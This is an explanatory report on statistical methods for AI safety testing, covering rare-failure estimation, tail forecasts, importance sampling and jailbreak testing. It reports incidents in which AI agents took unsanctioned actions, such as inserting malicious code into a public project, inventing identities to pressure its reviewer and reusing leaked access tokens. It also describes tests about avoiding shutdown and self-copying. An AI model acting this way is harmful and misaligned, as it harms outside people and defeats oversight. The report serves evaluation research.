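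The tail mean can reflect improvements that the percentile misses. If the developer of model A retrained it to fail 5 percent of the time on the ten worst requests instead of 50, the 95th percentile would stay at 1 percent, because it depends only on where the worst twentieth of the requests begins. The tail mean would fall from 10.8 to 1.8 percent. The maximum would fall too, but it depends on a single request, so one grading error can determine it. For most safety tests, the tail mean is a better headline figure than the percentile, with the maximum reported beside it once a human expert has checked the answers that produced that maximum.

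### Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

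If the true success rate is 30 percent, the same result supports very different figures.

| Statistic at 30% per attempt | Value |
|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 30% |
| At least one of 3 succeeds | 66% |
| At least one of 10 succeeds | 97% |
| All 3 succeed | 2.7% |
| All 10 succeed | 0.0006% |

The model would almost never finish ten exercises in a row, so a company would find it too unreliable for routine security testing. A criminal using it would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and this is the relevant figure because the safety claim concerns criminal use. The average of 22 steps is useful for tracking progress before any model can finish, but it doesn't measure the chance of a full takeover.

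However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in ten new attempts could be anywhere from 50 percent to nearly 100. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If both versions really succeeded 45 percent of the time, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about 26 percent of such comparisons. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, but this is no real evidence that it is worse than the Mythos version that succeeded in 3. Three successes do prove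 that the ability exists, which is enough for many decisions about safeguards.

AISI has released optstop, a tool for getting more precise estimates without repeating every task hundreds of times. It keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. This was true in the simulation, because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might warn the staff, which would lower the chance of success for the remaining nine. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already has access. The 30 percent success rate per attempt may also be too low for an attacker who can use more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and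 writes), because each attempt was limited to 100 million and performance was still improving at that limit.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Many safety tests end with no failures at all. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the tester sets this second quantity to 5 percent and solves for p. For large n the answer is very close to

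p = 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.1 percent, since a model with that rate would pass a test of this size about one time in twenty. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. A developer who wants a limit of one in a million at the same confidence needs about three million trials without a failure, or a method of extrapolating beyond the test, which adds assumptions.

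The approximation is slightly too high for small tests, but the exact figure is still large. A model that failed to finish AISI's simulated attack in all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 26 percent. When each model had ten attempts, "no model completed the task" is therefore weak evidence that the models cannot do it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day by multiplying these two numbers, which gives 1. But the product is the expected number of harmful answers, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1. The actual chance here is 63 percent.

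The rule of three also requires the trials to resemble the uses that the claim covers. Testing a model on 3,000 polite questions does not measure its failure rate under attack, and 3,000 samples from a single prompt do not bound the failure rate on any other prompt.

### Averages that hide the weak prompts

Suppose a model fails 2 percent of the time on half of its prompts and never fails on the other half, so its mean failure rate is 1 percent. In 300 attempts at each prompt, nearly all the vulnerable prompts would produce at least one failure, which is about 50 percent of all prompts. If every prompt had a failure rate of 1 percent, the mean would be the same, but 95 percent of prompts would produce at least one failure.

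The mean success rate here overstates how many prompts an attacker can break and understates how easily the vulnerable ones break. An attacker needs 35 attempts for an even chance of breaking a prompt with a 2 percent success rate, but would need 69 at the mean rate of 1 percent. The first error is always an overstatement because, for a given mean, repeated attempts break fewer prompts when success rates are more unequal. A tester therefore has to sample each prompt many times and keep the results separate, because a single average over all the samples cannot show whether the risk is spread thinly across prompts or concentrated in a few.

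Angell and colleagues ran this kind of test on five small language models with public weights, using 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, which samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. A language model trained for grading scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

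| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with five of the 313 requests on the usual test, but with about 230 under repeated sampling. With few samples, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but from about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. A buyer who compared the two models on only a few answers could therefore have chosen the one that gives harmful answers to more requests when sampled many times.

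The two columns differ in decoding method as well as number of answers, so a single answer at temperature 1.0 would have been a better baseline. This matters little for the main result, because the number of broken requests also kept rising as more answers were sampled at temperature 1.0.

Grading errors are a more serious worry, because each of the many samples gives the grader another chance to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests that received only safe answers would appear broken. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders are fallible but do not subtract their errors from these figures. The table allows a partial check, because Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer on only 17.9 percent of requests. Even if every one of those flags was a mistake, the false-alarm rate was about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would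 explain about 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74, so most of the increase is probably real. This assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers, which nobody has shown.

How much these figures matter depends on the threat model. Few people will ask the same question 10,000 times by hand, but a program can, and a test for that case should use as many samples as the attacker's budget allows. The attacker also has to find the useful answer among thousands of refusals, which could be a real obstacle when a wrong answer would endanger the person who follows it.

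### Incidents, runs and severity

Deciding what to count is a further problem in tests of agents. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

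| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives about 16 actions per 100 runs, which a careless reader could mistake for the share of runs that went wrong. That share is 8 percent, and it averages one model at 21 percent with several at zero. By the rule of three, the clean record of the other five models is consistent with a rate of up to about 7 percent, assuming all five behave alike.

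The count of actions depends heavily on how persistent a single agent was, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. It also depends on how the investigators divided activity into separate actions. The share of runs avoids both problems and is the better estimate of how often a deployment would go wrong under the same conditions.

Neither figure measures severity. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing its changes. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) describes one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as setting up a server to attack software on the test network. The setup did not work, and there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted it. Each case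 adds at least one to the same total. A regulator deciding how urgently to respond should give most weight to the first case, however rare it was.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Because one failure made others more likely, a confidence interval that treats the 122 runs as separate trials is too narrow. It would also be a mistake to put 8 percent into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to predict the next hundred runs. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

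Reporting by severity can also change a comparison. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73. If the flags were independent, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that flags at the two lower severity levels were almost equally common for both models. A count of all flags would therefore have hidden much of the improvement.

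Even so, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their targets through software that other people rely on. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's figure averages over its everyday coding work, while AISI's measures only one severe behaviour in simulations built to study it.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

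A test with equal numbers of prompts on each kind of harm implicitly treats them as equally common, which they aren't. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that belong to the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their first two products are correct, but the last two do not follow from the inputs printed beside them. The table below gives all four as expected failures per million requests.

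| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per million, recomputed | Failures per million, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | about 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 | about 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 | about 1,200 |

The printed results match almost exactly if the prevalences of the last two categories are swapped, so either the prevalence column or the result column is wrong. The table alone does not show which. Yu and colleagues' general point holds under either reading, because the refusal rates all lie between 80 and 98 percent, yet expected failures differ by a factor of more than 800 between the highest and lowest categories. But whether violence or sexual content ranks first depends on which column is wrong, and a team with limited time would want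 to know that ranking.

Prevalence weighting suits a claim about total exposure among ordinary users. On its own, it is a dangerous guide to priorities because it gives very little weight to rare and terrible requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Prevalence in past conversations also poorly predicts what a determined attacker will ask, since the attacker will target the model's weakest points.

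Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health also accounts for severity and the number of users. In conversations about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5 percent of cases. Yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers assumed it reached 59 percent of the relevant users and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3 percent. Divided by the estimated number of conversations, the burden was higher for Claude Sonnet 5 (about 0.52) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.34). A health agency needs the total to plan where to intervene, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

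The product can also include money. In a rough example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

0.6% failure rate × 1% of queries × 0.2% leading to a claim × 3.6 million queries × $31,591 per claim ≈ $13,600

The paper reports the expected loss only as an order of magnitude, about $10,000. The estimate implies roughly 0.43 claims a year, so the platform would face no claims in about two years out of three. In a bad year, the paper estimates that one severe claim could cost about $2.9 million, so the expected loss is not close to the loss in either a year without claims or a year with a severe one.

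Severity-weighted loss is still an average, so it is unreliable when rare events dominate the total. Navaie argues that when losses have a long tail, a safety claim has to describe the tail itself. Suppose one answer in 100 does one unit of harm and one in a million does a million units. The true average is 1.01 units per answer. A test of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of including no catastrophic answer, in which case the estimated average will be about 0.01, roughly a hundred times too low. For harms like these, a tester should report the probability of the severe outcome separately, with its upper limit, instead of including it in an expected loss.

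### Whether a maximum means anything

One possible objection to worst-case measures is that they are useless for choosing between language models. A model that samples from its full range of tokens gives some probability, however small, to almost any text, so the worst possible output of every such model is about equally bad, and they all get about the same score.

Angell and colleagues, for example, estimated that Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. An attacker making a billion attempts a day would need 200 days on average to get one such answer. It would be absurd to count this as a failure equivalent to a request that works half the time.

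The objection defeats a maximum taken over every possible output, but a tester has no need to use one. Taking the maximum over prompts of the failure probability already separates the two cases, since one prompt scores 0.000000000005 and the other 0.5. The tester then states how many prompts the claim covers and what probability counts as unacceptable. Angell and colleagues give a formula for requests that arrive at random from a known population:

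P(worst of n requests exceeds τ) = 1 − P(one request is at or below τ)ⁿ

where τ is the chosen threshold for the failure probability. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10 percent. The chance of meeting at least one such request is about 10 percent among 100 requests, 63 percent among 1,000 and almost 100 percent among 10,000. These figures differ between models and respond to improvement, so they can inform a decision. They apply to ordinary traffic, because an attacker does not choose requests at random.

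A developer who has to state the limits of a worst-case claim can choose convenient ones. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, none meant as an attack. The most harmful rewording of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimated failure probability from 5 in a trillion to 0.15 percent, or about one answer in 670. A developer who limited the claim to the original wording could truthfully report a negligible risk, even though a user who phrased the question differently could face a risk 300 million times as high. The limits should therefore come from the threat model. Anyone can easily reword a question, so a maximum that leaves out ordinary rewordings is too narrow for almost any safety claim, but leaving out a trillion repeated attempts is reasonable for nearly all claims.

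## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a test that samples real traffic will usually miss the worst prompts, because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and users then send it millions or billions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

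Making the test bigger helps only slowly. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks was large for a safety test, but by the rule of three, finding no failures in that many tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 18,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that simulations of real use lose precision as failures become rarer.

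The two main ways to estimate failures this rare are to extrapolate from prompts that came close to failing, and to make failures artificially common and then correct for the increase.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester who samples one answer per prompt will probably record both a prompt that never fails and a prompt that fails 1 percent of the time as safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in failure probability to predict how the worst prompt in a large deployment will behave. The method has five steps.

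1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of the m test prompts. The tester can sample many answers and count the failures or, more cheaply, read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and every possible score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100 percent.
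3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a survival probability S, the share of all prompts that should score higher. The highest of 1,000 prompts gets about 1 in 1,000, the second highest about 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: log S = aψ + b, where a is negative because high scores are rare.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and the matching failure probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

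(Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in the last step, but the plus sign follows from the line before it.)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, log S falls in a straight line at the top of the range. Jones and colleagues argue for this family by analogy with the regular way a model's error falls as its training grows. The analogy justifies trying a straight line but doesn't prove that it is correct, so the method should be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

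Suppose the prompt that ranks 1 in 100 has a failure probability of 0.001, and the one that ranks 1 in 1,000 has 0.01. Two points are enough to draw a line, although a real forecast would use ten. Between them, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. A straight line in ψ means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold step in rarity, so the forecaster divides by 1.5 for each further step.

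| Rank of prompt | −log p | ψ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

A straight line through log p itself would have reached 100 percent at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000 percent one step later.

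The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a failure probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.29, and at 0.005 it would be 0.044. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but ten prompts are still very little evidence about a hundred thousand.

### What the line can predict

Jones and colleagues define three quantities a developer might want to know. One is worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among the n prompts users send. In the example, it is about 13 percent for 100,000 prompts.

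Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the forecaster reads the line in reverse, from the threshold to the rarity of prompts that exceed it. In the example, a threshold of 10 percent gives a frequency of about one prompt in 51,000.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets a single answer:

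aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example holds, the worst 1 percent of prompts fail about 0.5 percent of the time on average. If the other 99 percent never fail, a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each has only a 5 percent chance of producing any failure. The chance rises to 39 percent for 10,000 prompts and 99 percent for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would therefore very likely see no failures, then see at least one over 100,000 prompts in use, even though the model had not changed and no single prompt was especially likely to fail.

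### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse wrote 100,000 requests for each. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They split the requests into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a simulated deployment of 10,000 to 90,000, made a forecast from the test set and compared it with the result for the worst request in the simulated deployment.

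For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores and used it to estimate the extremes. This is a log-normal fit because it treats −log p as log-normal. It extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the worst ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Mean log error, straight line | Mean log error, log-normal fit |
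|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful requests | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful requests (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple-choice questions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight-line fit was more accurate every time. It also underestimated the worst-query risk of harmful requests less often, in 34 percent of cases compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Such underestimates would falsely reassure a developer. The difference between the methods is largest for behaviour frequency, because a modest error in estimating the highest scores produces a very large error in estimating how many prompts cross a threshold.

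The results are less impressive in absolute terms. A mean log error of 1.7 means the forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error was below two percentage points, so many of the large misses probably involved probabilities too small for anyone to act on. A developer who makes a single forecast still cannot tell whether it is one of the large misses.

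Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average log error from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

Measuring the probability of a single target sentence took little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The forecast had a log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the worst test prompt. When the highest failure probability was below 50 percent in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75 percent of the time.

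The multiple-choice results concern a different kind of risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts were close, though a model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about three powers of ten, but the method is motivated by larger gaps, such as the six powers of ten between 1,000 test prompts and a billion uses. In the worked example, the line implies that a one-in-a-billion prompt would fail 67 percent of the time, but nobody has checked a forecast that long. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they also found that it tended to overestimate more as the forecast got longer.

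### Where the line bends

In the main independent test, Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the simulated deployment was only eight times as big as the test.

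An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. But the prompts came from real users, whereas in the original experiment a single model wrote all of the harmful requests from one set of instructions. Prompts from one source are more alike, which should make them easier to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the error to chance. The top prompt in a test of 1,000 is only roughly the 1-in-1,000 prompt. On average it is somewhat rarer than the usual plotting convention assumes, which pushes the forecast upwards. This may be one reason why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only 34 percent of the time. If so, their forecasts seem cautious partly because of the convention, and a developer should not count on that caution as a safety margin.

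The forecast will also be wrong if failure scores don't climb in a straight line as prompts get rarer. It will be too low if they climb faster and too high if they climb more slowly. The ten highest test scores may not show any bend, because it may begin beyond them.

The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 is in a language that the model's safety training neglected, and that the model fails on 90 percent of these. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 98 percent chance of containing none of them. In that case the fitted line would not change, and the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would still be 13 percent. But 100,000 uses would include about two of these prompts, so the true worst-query risk would be about 90 percent. Fitting the line differently would not help, because the test scores contain no information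 about the missing prompts.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures are easier to predict. They split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a simulated deployment, measure how badly the test set predicts the deployment, and train the model to reduce that error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allow only changes that lower the risk scores. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. In a simple simulated world with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14.

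A model whose failures are predictable would be very useful to a safety tester, and the method also lowered the worst risks. However, the developer needs either a large training set that already contains the rare kinds of input, or good reason to think the training carries over to kinds it didn't include. The method therefore works best for dangers the developer can already sample.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

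All these forecasts depend on accurate failure probabilities for individual prompts, and measuring them directly takes many samples. If 10,000 answers to a prompt include ten failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure probability is still about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Measuring 1,000 prompts this precisely would take ten million answers.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a long-established method for estimating rare events. They sample answers from a substitute model that fails much more often than the real one, and give each harmful answer a weight to correct for this. For a given prompt, the estimate is

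failure probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ [r(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₖ are the answers sampled from the substitute, r(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would give answer xᵢ, s(xᵢ) is the probability that the substitute would give it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The sum runs over all k answers.

For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the substitute gives one half the time. In 1,000 answers from the substitute, about 500 will be harmful. If the real model is 5,000 times less likely than the substitute to give each of these, each has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. A sample of 1,000 answers from the real model would have a 90 percent chance of containing no harmful answers.

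The weights in this example are perfectly even, and direct sampling would need about ten million answers to match that precision, or 10,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling on their benchmarks. The reduction is smaller than in the example because their weights are uneven, but it still lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 answers.

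Weights become uneven because each one is a product over every token in the answer. If the real model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5 percent higher than the substitute does, the weight is more than 17,000. A few such answers can determine the estimate, and a second run without them would give a very different figure. The problem gets worse as the substitute moves further from the real model, so the substitute that fails most often is not the best choice. Angell and colleagues search for one that keeps the estimate's variance low.

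A more serious problem arises if the real model can fail in ways that the substitute almost never does. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over endless repetitions, as long as the substitute gives some probability to every answer the real model could give. But that probability can be too small to help in practice. If half of the real model's failures are of a kind that the substitute produces once in a billion answers, nearly every run will miss them and put the risk at half its true value. The tester could not detect this from the results, because the failures that did turn up would have sensible weights.

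Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt and found good agreement for most prompts. The check is weakest for the rarest failures. A prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out prompts with no observed failures. Their estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is therefore an extrapolation that was not directly confirmed. Their finding that rewording a request can greatly raise its risk is better supported. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, 11 percent of the original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61 percent of the rewordings with the highest estimated risk.

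They also used the estimates to predict the worst failure probability among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. However, this was an easy test. The 7,725 prompts consisted of 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways. They split these prompts at random, using 30 percent for estimation and 70 percent for checking. Almost every request must have had rewordings in both parts, so the unseen prompts were new only in their phrasing.

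The method needs access to the real model's weights. A developer has them, but an outside tester of a closed model usually does not.

### Low-probability estimation

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate how rare a harmful answer is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier varied the prompt instead. In their setup, the model always gives its most likely answer, and the rare event is a prompt that produces the unwanted output. They called the problem low-probability estimation, which means estimating how likely the output is to have some property, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling.

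The study used three language models, of one, two and four layers, which were small enough to measure the true probability of a rare event by brute force. The event was one particular next token with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The study ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the brute-force run, so some of the "true" values are rough.

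Importance sampling was the most accurate. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal signals and calculates how often they would produce the token. It was less accurate, though its better version clearly beat ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless think that activation extrapolation deserves more work, because importance sampling over inputs has to find at least one input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaves only on a signal its testers cannot guess would present the same difficulty. The experiments covered single tokens and random strings, not harmful plans or real conversations,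 so for now this is an argument for research.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continue this work on similar small models. They found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used has no finite value for an estimate of zero. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, that rule is

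loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The loss grows without limit as the estimate q approaches zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule whose loss stays finite at zero and which lets the tester set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

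This choice changed which method performed best. Parulekar and Liu's own estimator had less bias and usually did better when both errors were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risk. But that tendency varies with the model and the event, so it isn't a margin of known size. It would be safer to report the less biased estimate and add an explicit margin.

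Their estimator uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into several less rare ones. The tester finds the worst tenth of a set of cases, generates more cases like those, finds the worst tenth of the new set, and repeats. If five rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 20 percent of the final set crosses the danger threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2 in a million.

Eshra and colleagues apply the same idea to complete answers from current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. They needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. Length suits this method because it shows how close each answer comes to the extreme. Closeness to a harmful answer is often harder to measure, since a refusal gives little sign of how near the model came to complying. A tester would need a grader that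 can rank near misses reliably.

Eshra and colleagues' probabilities also refer to an artificial set of prompts, which they generate by a mathematical rule from another model's vocabulary. They say the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, which supports this warning. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, add methods for studying what rare outputs have in common, but their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories, not harm.

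### Changing traffic, adapting users and wrong grades

Each of these estimates applies to a particular population of prompts. Jones and colleagues draw test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their results show only the effect of having more prompts. Real traffic also changes in kind when a product reaches new countries or gains new tools. If one kind of prompt goes from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 after someone shares it online, its contribution to the aggregate risk rises a hundredfold, and measurements of the old traffic could not have predicted the increase.

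Adaptive attackers are a harder problem for tail forecasts than drifting traffic, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may find a one-in-a-billion prompt within a few dozen attempts. A tail forecast can therefore support claims about ordinary users or attackers who submit prompts from a fixed list, but not about attackers who adapt.

False alarms from a grader can make a forecast too low even as they raise the measured failure rates. In the worked example, using the earlier grader, which catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, changes the two measured failure probabilities from 0.1 and 1 percent to 1.09 and 1.89 percent. The line between them becomes much flatter, so the forecast for 1 in 100,000 falls from 13 percent to 4.7 percent. If the grader instead makes most of its mistakes on a few unusual prompts, those prompts may take up the top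 ten places, and the forecast will reflect the grader's errors more than the model's behaviour. Since the forecast uses only ten prompts, a human expert can check a good sample of the answers to them before anyone fits the line.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue to forecast after release, tracking the highest failure probability in live traffic and refitting the line as it changes. This would detect gradual shifts and replace one long extrapolation with a series of short ones, for which the method has worked best. Developers could also use the forecasts to decide when to step in, for example if the forecast for the next month's traffic crosses a limit set before release.

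## Testing against an attacker who adapts

Tail forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt, so testers have to attack the system themselves. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which one person can reuse on a wide range of harmful requests.

### Why a fixed list of attacks is still a benchmark

A safeguard test that uses a fixed list of hostile prompts is still a benchmark, and its score measures resistance to known attacks. Once the list is public, a developer can train the model on it or block the prompts directly. The attack success rate then falls, even if new attacks work as well as before.

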